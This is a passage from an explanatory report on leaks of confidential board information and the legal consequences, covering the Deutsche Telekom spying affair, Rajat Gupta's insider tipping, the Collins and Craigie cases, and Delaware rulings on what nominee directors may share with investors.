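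An outside firm working for the security department soon named a person with the initials "WW" as the supposed source. The initials matched those of Wilhelm Wegner, who headed the company's works council and sat on the supervisory board. Ralf Kühn, whose Berlin firm analysed the phone records, later said his instructions were to prove that Wegner had been in contact with *Capital*'s journalists, as The Local reported in *Former Deutsche Telekom boss implicated in spy scandal* (2008).

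### Searching the company's own records

After the article appeared, the chief executive, Kai-Uwe Ricke, told the security department to find the source and prevent further leaks, but did not specify how. The department's head was ill, so a subordinate, whom the press called Klaus T., attended the meeting. In June 2005 Klaus T. told senior management that he suspected a particular member of the supervisory board. The management board indicated that it would need evidence it could use in court. Klaus T. responded by ordering a search of phone records, although he knew this was a crime.

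Security staff at Deutsche Telekom misused several of the company's systems for searching call records for signs of fraud, according to its *Report Data Privacy and Data Security 2010*. For several months they recorded every call to and from the mobile phones of two supervisory board members and two journalists. When another customer on Telekom's network called one of these phones, the system automatically began recording that customer's other calls.

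Klaus T. passed the data to Kühn's firm on disks or through a password-protected online folder, and the firm marked the calls it considered suspicious. Another employee supplied landline records. Klaus T. persuaded his colleagues to help by telling them that Ricke had ordered the collection. The trial court found that Ricke had not ordered it.

In September 2005 the firm found a phone contact between the suspected director and one of the journalists. Klaus T. ended the mobile surveillance but continued the landline surveillance. By early 2006 he had started a second project that wasn't a response to any particular leak. Kühn's firm read the press to find journalists who regularly wrote about Telekom's internal affairs, and was then supposed to use their call records to work out whom they knew in the company. Klaus T. wanted to identify the source quickly the next time something leaked. He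 added three more journalists to the list before stopping in June 2006.

The judgment describes seven direct targets: two directors and five journalists. Deutsche Telekom counted 50 people whose call data the department had collected, including works council members and union representatives, while DW reported about 40. The automatic recording of callers may account for some of the people beyond those seven. One of those affected, Jürgen Sonnenbrodt, sat on the works council of a Telekom call-centre subsidiary. According to Klingenberg in the weekly *Jungle World*, he pointed out that he had never been on the supervisory board and had no information from it.

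Deutsche Telekom later conceded that the grounds for suspicion were weak. According to its *Sonderuntersuchungsbericht* (2010), a special investigation report, the department had spied on people solely because they belonged to groups such as employee representatives or journalists.

Kühn's firm charged about €693,000 in two invoices that gave lump sums without describing the work. Klaus T. had the authority to confirm them himself, and the company paid in full. The trial court assumed in his favour that most of the money was for reading newspaper articles, which was legal.

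### How the affair became public

Deutsche Telekom learned of one misuse of phone records in the summer of 2007. René Obermann, who had succeeded Ricke, said the company had assumed that nobody broke the law and had dealt with the matter internally. In April 2008 the company received evidence of a much wider operation, and on 14 May Obermann informed the public prosecutor in Bonn, according to the US magazine *Time*. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* broke the story ten days later.

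The Independent reported that the evidence had apparently reached the press through the Berlin firm, which complained that Telekom had not paid its fee. The BGH judgment gives this some support. In 2008 the firm's managing director demanded money he claimed Telekom still owed, and threatened to fight back through the media if he did not get it. If he carried out that threat, Telekom's investigation led to a leak that was much more damaging than the one it was meant to trace.

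Data protection law prevented the company from looking up whose numbers were in the files, so it had to wait for prosecutors to identify the other victims. In November 2008 it learned that these victims included works council members. In Deutsche Telekom's *Public prosecutor's office informs targets in spying scandal*, Manfred Balz, the management board member for data privacy, called the affair a breach of press freedom and of employees' right to co-determination.

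### One prison sentence

Prosecutors investigated Ricke and Klaus Zumwinkel, the former chairman of the supervisory board, but closed both cases on 14 June 2010 for lack of evidence (Breitenbach, 2010, *Probe dropped*). Both men had denied the accusations. The prosecutors charged Klaus T., Kühn and two other former members of the security department.

What senior management knew remains in dispute. Kühn said in 2008 that the contract came from the highest level. When the trial opened on 3 September 2010, Klaus T. admitted arranging the surveillance on his own authority but claimed that top managers had known about it since at least September 2005 and had not objected. According to DW's *Telekom scandal* (2010), the prosecutor promised to look at Ricke's role again, but the company's data privacy report in March 2011 still described the investigation of both executives as dropped.

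Kühn and Klaus T. each had an interest in shifting the blame upwards, and the court found that Klaus T. had lied about Ricke's orders. But that finding concerns who ordered the collection, not whether executives later learned of it. Management had asked for proof that would stand up in court against a member of the board that supervised it, so it should have wanted to know how its security department would get that proof.

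On 30 November 2010 the Bonn Regional Court sentenced Klaus T. to three and a half years in prison for seven counts of violating the secrecy of telecommunications, three of breach of trust and one of fraud. He had obtained €150,000 from the company by pretending he needed it to buy back phone cards that could be manipulated. He spent it on himself, along with most of an earlier advance of €25,000. Two of the breach-of-trust counts concerned Kühn's invoices. The contracts were void where they covered illegal work, so Klaus T. had made the company pay money it did not owe.

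The Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction and the sentence on 10 October 2012. The proceedings against the two other employees had ended when they paid a fine. Kühn argued that he was unfit to stand trial, and the court separated his case from the others.

### Compensation and new controls

Deutsche Telekom agreed on individual compensation with the lawyers for the supervisory board members, works council members and union representatives, and opened talks with journalists and other victims. It also promised about €1.7 million to charities. In May 2011 shareholders approved the company's settlements with Ricke and Zumwinkel, but the company's published voting results do not show what the settlements covered.

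Deutsche Telekom announced at the time that it had asked Gerhard Schäfer, a retired federal judge, to draw up a new data security plan. It also reorganised and renamed the security department. A second person now had to check investigations, and the department could hire outside investigators only through the purchasing office, with the company's head of white-collar crime law involved. The data privacy department had to approve every new search filter in the fraud-detection systems, and the systems logged what their users did. Lothar Schröder, a union official on the supervisory board whom *Time* had named among the targets, inspected the systems in April 2010 as chairman of the company's data privacy advisory board.

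These controls addressed a problem older than the *Capital* article. The special investigation reviewed files from 1998 to 2007 and found 84 other serious cases. In one, the department had commissioned a report on the property, bank account movements and daughter's job of an employee representative on a foreign subsidiary's supervisory board. The company considered none of these cases comparable to the spying affair, but they suggest that Klaus T. worked in a department that was used to collecting private information. The new rules made it harder for one manager to order, carry out and pay for such work.

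### Three differences from Hewlett-Packard

Deutsche Telekom held the phone records itself, so Klaus T. needed only a few colleagues with access to the company's systems. The journalists were exposed because they used its phone network. At HP, outsiders had to deceive phone companies, whose staff had a chance to refuse. A frontier AI company that stores its users' conversations could be in a similar position to Deutsche Telekom if a director or a reporter used its products.

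The German court also punished someone more central to the operation. Klaus T. was the manager who had ordered the search, while at HP only a subcontractor went to prison. No court convicted the people at the top of either company.

HP found a source who, according to its chairman, admitted to most of the leaks, but Deutsche Telekom never established who its source was. The contact in September 2005 showed that a director and a journalist had been in touch by phone, but not what they had talked about. The director headed a works council, a role that gives legitimate reasons to speak to the business press. In its judgment seven years later, the BGH still called him only the "supposed" informant.

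### What representatives may pass on

The affair therefore provides no evidence that employee representatives leak more than other directors. Their position is still awkward, because they owe their duties to the company but the staff who chose them may expect a warning if the board is discussing redundancies. The German Stock Corporation Act requires them to keep the same secrets as the shareholders' representatives, even from their own works council and union.

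The Act makes an exception for directors who joined the board at the request of a public authority. Section 394 lets them include confidential information in the reports they owe that authority, if it matters for the purpose of the reports. Section 395 requires the officials who handle the reports to keep the information secret. These rules let a public shareholder stay informed without releasing everyone involved from confidentiality, but they also mean that more people know the secret.

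European Union law adds a test for information that could move the share price. The European Court of Justice set out this test in *Grøngaard and Bang* (2005), a Danish criminal case. Knud Grøngaard was an employee-elected director of RealDanmark, a listed financial company, and also held office in a finance workers' union. In August 2000, after an extraordinary board meeting, he told the union's chairman, Allan Bang, about a planned merger with Danske Bank. Bang then told two deputies and a colleague in the union's administration. When the companies announced the merger that October, RealDanmark's shares rose by about 65 per cent.

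Danish prosecutors charged both men with unlawful disclosure. The EU's insider-dealing directive of 1989 allowed someone with inside information to pass it on only "in the normal course of the exercise of his employment, profession or duties". The Danish court asked whether that exception covered what Grøngaard had told Bang and what Bang had told his colleagues.

The European judges allowed a union representative to make such a disclosure only if it was closely linked to the representative's duties and strictly necessary for carrying them out. National courts must read this exception narrowly, bearing in mind that each further disclosure makes it more likely that someone will exploit the information, and that news of a merger is especially sensitive. The same test applied to Bang when he told his colleagues. A representative's duties depend largely on national law, so the judges left it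 to the Danish court to decide whether the two men had broken the rule.

An employee director who needs a union expert's advice on job losses before a board vote could argue that telling the expert is necessary. It would be much harder to show that the union's whole leadership needed to know, or that the news could not wait for the public announcement. Briefing a reporter would almost certainly fail the test. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has since replaced the earlier rules, keeps a similar exception.

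The ruling covers only inside information. If an employee director tells the union how colleagues argued about redundancies, and the argument would not affect the share price, whether that is a breach depends on national law. In Germany it probably is, because the Stock Corporation Act protects confidential deliberations whatever their effect on the market.

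## Goldman Sachs, 2008: a director who passed board news to a trader

Rajat Gupta was a director of the investment bank Goldman Sachs during the 2008 financial crisis. Twice that autumn, about a minute after leaving a confidential board call, he was on the phone to Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund group Galleon. Galleon bought Goldman shares minutes after the first conversation and sold shares the morning after the second. Nobody recorded either conversation, but in 2012 a jury convicted Gupta of securities fraud and conspiracy.

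### Two board calls

Gupta had once run the consulting firm McKinsey, and he and Rajaratnam were friends and business partners. *USA v. Gupta* (Kearse, 2014), the federal appeals court's ruling on Gupta's conviction, describes their ties. Both men had invested in a fund called Voyager. Gupta chaired another fund, in which Rajaratnam had invested $50 million, and in early 2008 Gupta became chairman of Galleon International, with a 15 per cent stake. Rajaratnam's assistant, Caryn Eisenberg, could put only five people through to him near the end of the trading day, including Gupta.

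At 3:15 p.m. on 23 September 2008, Goldman's directors met by telephone to approve a $5 billion investment by Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Goldman planned to announce it after the stock market closed at 4 p.m. Gupta joined from a conference room at McKinsey and stayed on the line until 3:53. At about 3:54 his assistant dialled Rajaratnam's direct line and connected the conference room to it. The indictment put the gap between the two calls at about 16 seconds, Courthouse News reported in 2011. Eisenberg testified that a man whose voice she knew told her he urgently needed to speak to "Raj". The connection lasted 30 to 35 seconds.

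As he hung up, Rajaratnam told a trader, Ananth Muniyappa, to buy 100,000 Goldman shares. Muniyappa bought 67,200 before the market closed. Gary Rosenbach, a co-founder of Galleon, bought another 200,000, most of them for Rajaratnam's own portfolio, which specialised in technology companies. Together these shares cost more than $33 million. Goldman announced the Buffett investment at about 6 p.m., and at its peak the next morning its share price was up nearly 7 per cent. Galleon made a profit of more than $1 million on the purchases.

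On another call, on 23 October, Goldman's executives told the directors that the bank would make a loss that quarter, its first as a public company. Wall Street analysts were still forecasting a profit. Gupta left the call at 4:49 p.m., and a minute later his assistant rang Rajaratnam's office again. This time the call lasted about twelve and a half minutes. The market had already closed. Rajaratnam sold 50,000 Goldman shares at 9:31 the next morning, one minute after trading opened, and another 100,000 by 10:37. Goldman did not announce the loss until 16 December. Prosecutors calculated that selling early saved Rajaratnam more than $3.8 million.

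### When passing on a secret becomes a crime

A director who repeats what he heard in a board meeting has probably broken his duty of confidentiality, but he has not necessarily committed insider trading. To convict someone of tipping, US prosecutors have to prove four things:

1. The person owed the company a duty to keep the information secret, as every director does.
2. He disclosed material non-public information in breach of that duty.
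3. He stood to gain some personal benefit from the disclosure.
4. Someone who knew that the information came from such a breach traded on it.

Most of the legal argument has been about the benefit to the insider. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court made this benefit the test of whether the insider had broken his duty. *United States v. Martoma* (2018), an appeals ruling, lists some of the benefits that count. The insider may have a relationship with the recipient that suggests a favour in return, or may intend to benefit that person. A gift of information to a relative or friend who trades also counts, because it resembles the insider trading on the information himself and giving them the profits.

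At Gupta's trial, Judge Jed Rakoff told the jurors that the benefit need not be financial. Keeping a good relationship with a frequent business partner could be enough, according to Midpage's summary of *Gupta v. United States* (2019). Gupta challenged this instruction after the appeals court took a stricter view of personal benefit in the *Newman* case (2014). The Supreme Court then rejected part of *Newman*, as the law firm Patterson Belknap explains in *Rajat Gupta's Insider Trading Conviction Affirmed*, and in January 2019 the appeals court let Gupta's conviction stand.

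Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that Rajaratnam had paid for the tips. The benefit requirement offers little protection to the many directors who do business with people who trade shares. It offers more to a director who talks to a reporter to win a boardroom argument and expects nothing from anyone who trades.

### How prosecutors identified the source

All the evidence that Gupta had passed on the information was circumstantial, as Kearse acknowledged. The government had a court-approved wiretap on Rajaratnam's mobile phone, but Gupta had rung the office line. Prosecutors had to match the times of the board calls with telephone records and Galleon's trades.

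The wiretap helped because it recorded Rajaratnam talking about the calls afterwards. On the morning after the Buffett deal, he told his principal trader that he had received a call "saying something good might happen to Goldman". On 24 October he told a Galleon manager in Singapore that he had heard "from somebody who's on the Board of Goldman Sachs" that the bank would lose $2 a share, when analysts expected it to make $2.50.

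The government recorded one conversation between the two men, on 29 July 2008. Gupta told Rajaratnam that Goldman's board had discussed buying a commercial bank or an insurance company, and that the directors were divided. Even the fact that the board had discussed the subject was confidential. But the three securities fraud convictions all concerned the two unrecorded conversations, because the trades in the charges followed those.

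Gupta's lawyers argued that he had no reason to do Rajaratnam a favour. Rajaratnam had secretly withdrawn $25 million from Voyager, in which Gupta lost all of his $10 million, and Gupta's daughter testified that her father was upset about the investment on 20 September. The lawyers said he had called Rajaratnam only to ask about Voyager. But the defence could not easily explain why Galleon had traded so soon after both calls, and Gupta had left Rajaratnam a friendly voicemail on 10 October.

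The defence also suggested another source, David Loeb, a Goldman salesman who often rang Rajaratnam. Rakoff excluded the defence's emails and recordings, which concerned other companies, partly because no witness had shown that they contained inside information. Goldman kept Loeb's division separate from the one that arranged the Buffett investment, and Eisenberg testified that Loeb was not the urgent caller. The appeals court upheld Rakoff's rulings and the convictions in March 2014.

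The jury convicted Gupta on four of the six counts. Rakoff sentenced him to two years in prison, fined him $5 million and ordered him to pay about $6.2 million in restitution. In a separate civil case, the SEC (2013) obtained a $13.9 million penalty and a permanent ban on his serving as an officer or director of a public company.

The SEC had also accused Gupta of passing other tips. According to *SEC reveals how Rajat Gupta allegedly tipped off Rajaratnam*, an article in the Indian newspaper DNA, the SEC alleged that Galleon bought more than 80,000 Goldman shares on 22 September after the two men "very likely" spoke. None of the fraud counts on which the jury convicted Gupta covered that purchase.

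### Why a trade is easier to trace

Hewlett-Packard and Deutsche Telekom had also searched phone records for their leakers, but the records could not show what anyone had said. Gupta's prosecutors had Galleon's trades as well, which suggested what he had told Rajaratnam. Galleon spent millions on Goldman shares for a technology portfolio in the last four minutes of the trading day. Funds do not usually buy bank shares that way for such a portfolio, and the most obvious explanation was that Rajaratnam had just learned about the Buffett deal.

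Unlike a company, the government could also tap a phone with a court's approval and put Galleon's staff on the witness stand. Anil Kumar, who had pleaded guilty to giving Rajaratnam inside information about a different company, testified as well.

A newspaper article shows what leaked and roughly when, but the reporter may have spoken to several people over several weeks and has good reason to protect them all. A leak to a rival may leave no evidence. If a director of an AI company described an unreleased model to a friend at a competitor, the competitor might only change the order of its research, which would leave no trading record.

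A trade helps expose a leak only if somebody investigates it. The case against Gupta grew out of a government investigation into insider trading at Galleon that had lasted several years. If he had tipped a friend who traded in small amounts and whom nobody suspected, investigators might never have obtained the phone records.

### Innate Immunotherapeutics, 2017

Christopher Collins, a Republican congressman from New York, was a director of Innate Immunotherapeutics, an Australian biotechnology company, and one of its largest shareholders. Innate's value depended on a single drug for multiple sclerosis. At 6:55 p.m. on 22 June 2017, the chief executive emailed the directors that the drug had failed its clinical trial. Collins, who was at a White House picnic, replied at 7:10 and then began calling his son Cameron, who also owned Innate shares. They connected at 7:16 and spoke for more than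 six minutes. These times come from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Congressman Christopher Collins Sentenced For Insider Trading Scheme* (2020).

Cameron Collins, the director's son, started selling the next morning and sold about 1.4 million shares before the company announced the result on 26 June. He also told his fiancée, her parents and a friend. Her father, Stephen Zarsky, told his own brother, sister and a friend. The news took less than a day to spread from the director to the fiancée's relatives. Together, the people who received it avoided more than $768,000 in losses, because the shares fell by 92 per cent on the first trading day after the announcement.

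Collins did not sell his own shares and lost millions of dollars. Prosecutors did not accept this as a sign of innocence, arguing in *Congressman Christopher Collins And Others Charged In Manhattan Federal Court* (2018) that he could hardly have sold because congressional ethics investigators were already looking into his dealings with Innate and had interviewed him 17 days earlier. Under the *Dirks* test, it was enough that he had given the information to his son as a gift.

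Collins pleaded guilty, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to 26 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Part of the sentence was for lying to the FBI. In a settlement, the SEC (2019) barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. He had served about ten weeks when President Donald Trump gave him a full pardon in December 2020, "at the request of many Members of Congress", according to the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2020). He later said he had been under pressure to plead guilty, as Wooten (2026) reported in *Disgraced former WNY Congressman running in Florida* during Collins's unsuccessful attempt to return to Congress.

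### Church & Dwight, 2022 to 2024

James Craigie had been chief executive and then chairman of Church & Dwight, a US maker of household products, before he became one of its independent directors. He was also a close friend of one of its executives. Between 2020 and 2023 he took the executive and his wife on holidays abroad and spent more than $100,000 on their travel, according to the complaint that the SEC (2024) filed against him. The company's annual questionnaire for directors covered relationships with management, but Craigie never mentioned any. Before the executive made a presentation to the board, Craigie warned him not to mention their connection because it would make Craigie look biased.

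In 2022 the board began looking for a new chief executive and told its members to keep the process secret. One of the candidates was an executive who was Craigie's friend. Craigie told him about the search, and later said he had done so to dissuade him from resigning. Craigie also recommended an outside candidate without telling the board that this person had once been his friend's boss. Craigie and his friend had discussed how appointing the outsider might clear the way for the friend to take over later.

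The company learned of the friendship in February 2023. It stopped the search, its chief executive postponed his retirement, and a special committee of the board investigated. The board concluded that Craigie had broken the company's code of conduct by concealing the friendship and disclosing confidential information.

The SEC charged Craigie with causing the company to wrongly tell shareholders that he was independent. It did not accuse anyone of trading on what he had said, so the law on tipping did not apply. Craigie settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC, he agreed to pay $175,000 and accept a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director, subject to court approval.

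### What the penalties can deter

After winning its case against Gupta, the SEC described the result as "a clear message to board members". His fine, restitution and civil penalty came to about $25 million, roughly five times what Galleon had gained or saved on the trades in the case, and he also went to prison. Less than four years after that announcement, Collins tipped his son about a company while under investigation over that same company. Collins's case shows that severe penalties do not stop everyone, but nobody can count the directors who kept quiet because of what happened to Gupta.

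Both men made phone calls within minutes of hearing the news, leaving a record that investigators could easily follow. They may have given little thought to getting caught. If so, longer prison sentences would not have deterred them, but a reminder that investigators compare phone records with trades might have.

The convictions don't show how often directors tip without getting caught, because only cases with good evidence reach court. They are also of little use for understanding leaks that involve no trading. Craigie disrupted a listed company's choice of its next chief executive, but the SEC could act only because he had hidden the friendship from shareholders. If he had disclosed it and still leaked details of the search, the SEC would have had no false statement to charge him with, and any punishment would have been up to the company.

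## Shocking Technologies and Illumina: directors who share information with investors

Rajat Gupta had no legitimate reason to tell a fund manager what Goldman's board was discussing. A nominee director is in a more awkward position, because the investor that put him on the board wants to know what the board knows and may also pay his salary, but his duties are to the company. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), in *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors*, explain that a director cannot simply defer to the shareholder who chose him, even one who controls the company, but they find it less clear whether he may tell that shareholder what he learns. Laster, the judge in *Kalisman v. Friedman*, wrote some of the main rulings on this question.

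In one Delaware case, a director told a prospective investor how few options the company had for raising money. In another, a director passed confidential legal advice to the investor whose business employed him. The court ruled against both disclosures, but for different reasons.

### Shocking Technologies

Shocking Technologies was a small private company in San Jose, California, that developed materials to protect electronic devices from static electricity. Its revenue in 2011 was less than $300,000, so it depended on its investors for cash. One of them, Simon Michael, joined the board in 2009, chosen by Balch Hill Partners, a fund he managed. This account comes from the Court of Chancery's post-trial judgment, *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012).

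Michael fell out with the founder and chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, in August 2011. Kosowsky had asked for 1.25 million share options, twice his award the year before, and the other two directors then serving supported him. Michael concluded that Kosowsky controlled them. He also complained that investors in the later funding rounds had supplied about 60 per cent of the company's capital but could choose only one of its six directors. He wanted them to have a second seat. Michael and his associates held about 40 per cent of those investors' shares, far more than anyone else, so they would probably have picked the new director.

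At a board meeting on 2 September, the company's lawyer urged Michael not to talk separately to its strategic investors, but Michael had a plan that depended on doing so. In an email to another investor, he described a "big Stick" approach and predicted that Kosowsky would throw a fit and then compromise to keep the company funded. Five witnesses recalled Michael saying that he would put his own interests above the company's, though he denied saying it.

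The money was most likely to come from Littelfuse, a maker of surge-protection products. Littelfuse held warrants (rights to buy more shares on fixed terms) that expired on 5 December 2011. Shocking would get $3 million if Littelfuse used them, and apparently had no other plan if it did not.

Michael repeatedly told Paul Dickinson of Littelfuse that it had the leverage to demand better terms, perhaps including a board seat. He had also learned as a director that no other investor was then likely to put in money, and he told Dickinson so. People involved with Shocking generally believed that two other well-known investors were still considering it, but Dickinson now knew that Littelfuse had no competition. On one call, Michael refused to discuss the details until Dickinson called him back, apparently because he thought it would look better if Dickinson had placed the call.

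Vice Chancellor Noble found Michael disloyal on two grounds. Michael had tried to hold back cash that the company needed to survive, and he had given confidential information to the other side in a negotiation, hoping that the other side would gain at the company's expense. Noble held that this disclosure was a breach in itself.

Michael said that he had been trying to improve how the company was run, and that it would benefit in the long term despite the short-term pain. Noble accepted that his motives were mixed, but held that even good intentions could not excuse steps that would foreseeably do the company serious harm. A dissenting director could still criticise the majority and share his concerns with other shareholders. Michael had done this at a shareholders' meeting on 28 November, and Noble did not count it against him.

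That distinction is the main reason Shocking won no damages. Littelfuse used its warrants on time. It had also been considering investing another $10 million to $15 million. It did not do so that winter, but Dickinson was discouraged mostly by the open quarrel at the shareholders' meeting. In April 2012 Littelfuse invested $10 million on better terms and got the right to choose a director. Shocking blamed Michael for those terms. Noble thought that Michael's information was out of date by then, and that Dickinson, who attended board meetings as an observer, could work out for himself that nobody else was offering money.

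Noble also refused to make Michael pay Shocking's legal fees. The disloyalty had done little harm, if any, and Noble worried that a board majority could use the threat of such fees to silence an inconvenient colleague. The company proved who had leaked, what he had said and why, and won on the central question, but it recovered only minor court costs. It also could not count on a judge to remove Michael. The Delaware Court of Chancery's April 2012 letter ruling, *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, cites significant authority that judges cannot remove a properly chosen director for disloyalty unless a statute allows it.

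### What authority the ruling keeps

Lawyers can no longer rely on Noble's judgment as a precedent. On 29 May 2015 the Court of Chancery vacated, or cancelled, its own decision under its Rule 60. Fox Rothschild's *Court Vacates Memorandum Opinion Under Rule 60(b)* (2015) explains that part of this rule lets a party ask the court to vacate a decision in the interests of justice because of events beyond the party's control. This is different from a higher court reversing a decision because the judge made a mistake.

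The judgment is still useful as one judge's reasoning about facts that rarely reach trial. The older cases behind it still stand, including *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the source of Delaware's rule that a director must not harm the company. But a board that threatens a director with *Shocking* today is citing a cancelled decision, and articles written before 2015, such as Laster and Zeberkiewicz's, treat it as good law. Even if the court had left it in place, the decision would offer little guidance on a director who exposes misconduct. The law firm Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* points out that Michael's information was not about wrongdoing.

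### What the board must show a nominee director

The Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) quotes rulings that entitle each director to whatever information the others receive. Unless the directors have agreed otherwise, managers cannot choose which directors to inform. Shocking's other directors therefore could not have solved their problem with Michael by sending him fewer papers.

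The rule rests on the idea that a board decides as a group. Laster and Zeberkiewicz trace it to *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co.* (1915), in which the Court of Chancery reasoned that absent directors might have talked the majority out of its decision. So even a director who is certain to lose the vote is entitled to proper notice of the meeting, a chance to speak and the information he needs.

Jason Kalisman's fellow directors at Morgans Hotel Group ignored this in 2013, which led to *Kalisman v. Friedman*. Kalisman was a founding member of OTK Associates, the company's largest shareholder, with 13.9 per cent. After OTK announced that it would nominate candidates for the board, the other directors began meeting in secret. When Kalisman asked for information, he was told that nothing was in the works. He learned otherwise when the company's lawyer emailed him eleven documents, totalling hundreds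 of pages, for a meeting the next day to approve a refinancing. Laster ordered the company to give Kalisman the legal advice that the other directors had received before they openly formed a group without him. In May, Laster also blocked the resolutions that the board had passed on 30 March, because of inadequate notice and other procedural failures.

A board does have some lawful ways to keep legal advice from a hostile director. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Pearl City Elevator, Inc. v. Rod Gieseke, et al* (2020) describes three of them as settled law:

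- The company and the director, or his sponsor, can agree in advance to limit what he receives.
- The board can openly form a committee that excludes him. The committee can hire its own lawyers, and their advice stays secret as far as its work requires.
- The board can withhold advice on a matter once his interests clearly conflict with the company's and he knows it. He can then hire his own lawyer or challenge the decision in court.

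A board cannot use any of these methods in secret. *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* (Laster, 2023) concerned a board that tried. Ira Weiss, a partner in a venture capital firm, was one of three directors of FairXchange, which ran a futures exchange. In 2021 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase offered to buy FairXchange. Weiss wanted to hire an investment bank and look for alternatives first. The other two directors started leaving him out of the discussions and arranged for a group of shareholders to remove him, which the shareholders did the day after he formally demanded the company's papers.

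Their secrecy toward Weiss gained the two directors a few weeks at most. They had not formed a committee or told him that they regarded him as an opponent, so when the funds he managed later went to court over the value of their shares, Laster ordered the company to produce the legal advice it had received while Weiss was on the board.

A board has even less room to withhold ordinary business information. A director may lose his right to it if he plans to misuse it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Orders Company to Provide Privileged Communications to Dissident Director* (2013), but the other directors have to prove the plan. A general suspicion that he talks to his sponsor isn't enough. Before a leak, a board will rarely have more than that suspicion, so it usually has to trust a nominee director and respond if he leaks.

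### When the investor may see it too

The earlier of the two well-known statements in favour of sponsors comes from *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant Holdings* (1996). Moore had helped finance a management buyout, and an agreement with Cordant gave Moore the right to appoint a director. Cordant later offered to buy back Moore's shares, and Moore refused. The board then began excluding Moore's representative, Mr Rogers, from its discussions about the shares.

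Moore sued and asked for the legal advice the other directors had seen. Vice Chancellor Jacobs held that Rogers was entitled to the advice and that Moore therefore was too. Everyone had understood that Rogers was on the board as Moore's representative and would serve only as long as Moore wanted him. Nothing in the agreement stopped Moore from receiving the information that Rogers received.

In *Kalisman*, Laster put the point more broadly. He wrote that if everyone understands that a director represents the shareholder who chose him, that shareholder is "generally entitled to the same information as the director". Investors' lawyers like to quote this sentence, but Laster did not have to rule on OTK's rights, because Kalisman had promised not to share privileged information with OTK. *Constituency Directors* (2016), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, therefore treats the sentence as dicta,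 a judge's remark that does not bind later courts.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (2013) records that the remark also came with a warning that the director could be held accountable for any misuse. The National Law Review's *Must Designated Business and Corporate Directors Keep Secret* finds the remark hard to reconcile with what Chancellor Allen had written on the subject twenty years earlier in *Holdgreiwe v. The Nostalgia Network*.

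Other judges had reached similar results for a more practical reason. Weiss ran the funds that had invested in FairXchange, and he could not forget what he knew about the company when he worked on the funds' business. As Laster put it, a human being "has only one brain". In *AOC v. Horsham* (1992), two directors of an oil company indirectly owned all of the fund that wanted the board's legal advice, and the court treated the fund as if it were a board member. In the CBS litigation of 2018, Ms Redstone was both a director and the key decision-maker at the controlling shareholder.

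Such a director may even have a duty to report to the investor. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs* (2000), the director was also chief executive of a shareholder with a 50 per cent stake. The judge thought it unreasonable to make him promise to tell that shareholder nothing, because he would normally have a duty to report what he found. The judge gave the shareholder the same right as its director to inspect the records, but attached conditions for both, according to the text on FindLaw.

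### Illumina

Carl Icahn, an activist investor, hoped to extend this reasoning to an ordinary employee. In 2020 Illumina, a US company that makes tools for genetic analysis, agreed to pay $8 billion for GRAIL, a cancer-test developer it had once owned. It completed the deal in August 2021, while regulators in the US and the European Union were still reviewing it. Both later ordered Illumina to sell GRAIL, and the European Commission fined it €432 million for not waiting for approval. Icahn's funds bought about 1.4 per cent of Illumina in 2023 and nominated three candidates for its board. In May the shareholders elected one of them, Andrew Teno, who worked for another of Icahn's companies.

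According to *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (Fioravanti, 2024), Teno then read confidential papers on the board's website, including legal advice from before his time as a director, and passed information from them to Icahn and his affiliates. They used it to write a lawsuit against current and former directors over the GRAIL deal. They filed the suit under seal in October 2023. Illumina asked the court to remove every passage based on what Teno had supplied.

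Nobody disputed Teno's right to read the papers, but the court had to decide whether he could share them. Drawing on three decades of cases, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti identified two situations in which a director may pass confidential or privileged information to an investor. In one, the investor put the director on the board through a contractual right or its own voting power. In the other, the director controls the investor or owes it a fiduciary duty, as a fund manager does.

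Neither applied. Icahn's funds had no contract giving them a seat, and with 1.4 per cent of the shares they could nominate Teno but not elect him on their own. Teno did not run the funds or owe them a fund manager's duties, and they did not claim he had any influence over them. The funds argued that, since they nominated him and everyone knew who employed him, Illumina could not reasonably have expected him to keep its secrets from Icahn. Fioravanti thought this stretched the earlier cases too far.

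Teno had also agreed in writing to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred him from sharing confidential information except as his duties required. Notices on the board's website prohibited users from sharing the site's contents beyond senior management, the board and its lawyers. Teno said he had mentioned at a board dinner that he told Icahn "the important stuff", and that nobody had objected. Fioravanti was unimpressed, partly because the notices had gone up shortly after that dinner. Still, if a director heard this and did not object, the company missed an easy chance to stop the sharing months before the lawsuit.

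In January 2024 Fioravanti ordered the passages struck from the complaint, even though it was under seal, because Icahn's side was still using information it had no right to have. He repeated an earlier judge's rule that people who have "someone else's stuff" must give it back.

He also accepted that Teno should not be able to help Icahn avoid the usual procedure for getting company records. Shortly before the election, Icahn's funds had requested documents about GRAIL under Section 220. Illumina had offered some non-privileged documents if the funds signed a confidentiality agreement, but they never replied.

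On 11 April 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an immediate appeal, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*. The judges found no exceptional circumstances that would justify an appeal at that stage, as Bloomberg Law's *Icahn Loses Appeal of Order in Ongoing Delaware Illumina Suit* reported, so their refusal was not an endorsement of Fioravanti's reasoning.

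The order punished Icahn, the recipient, more than Teno, the source. Mondaq (2024) notes that Fioravanti did not address whether Teno was liable for breaching his duty and the code of conduct. The order could remove paragraphs from a complaint, but it could not make Icahn forget information he should not have seen.

### How the rulings fit together

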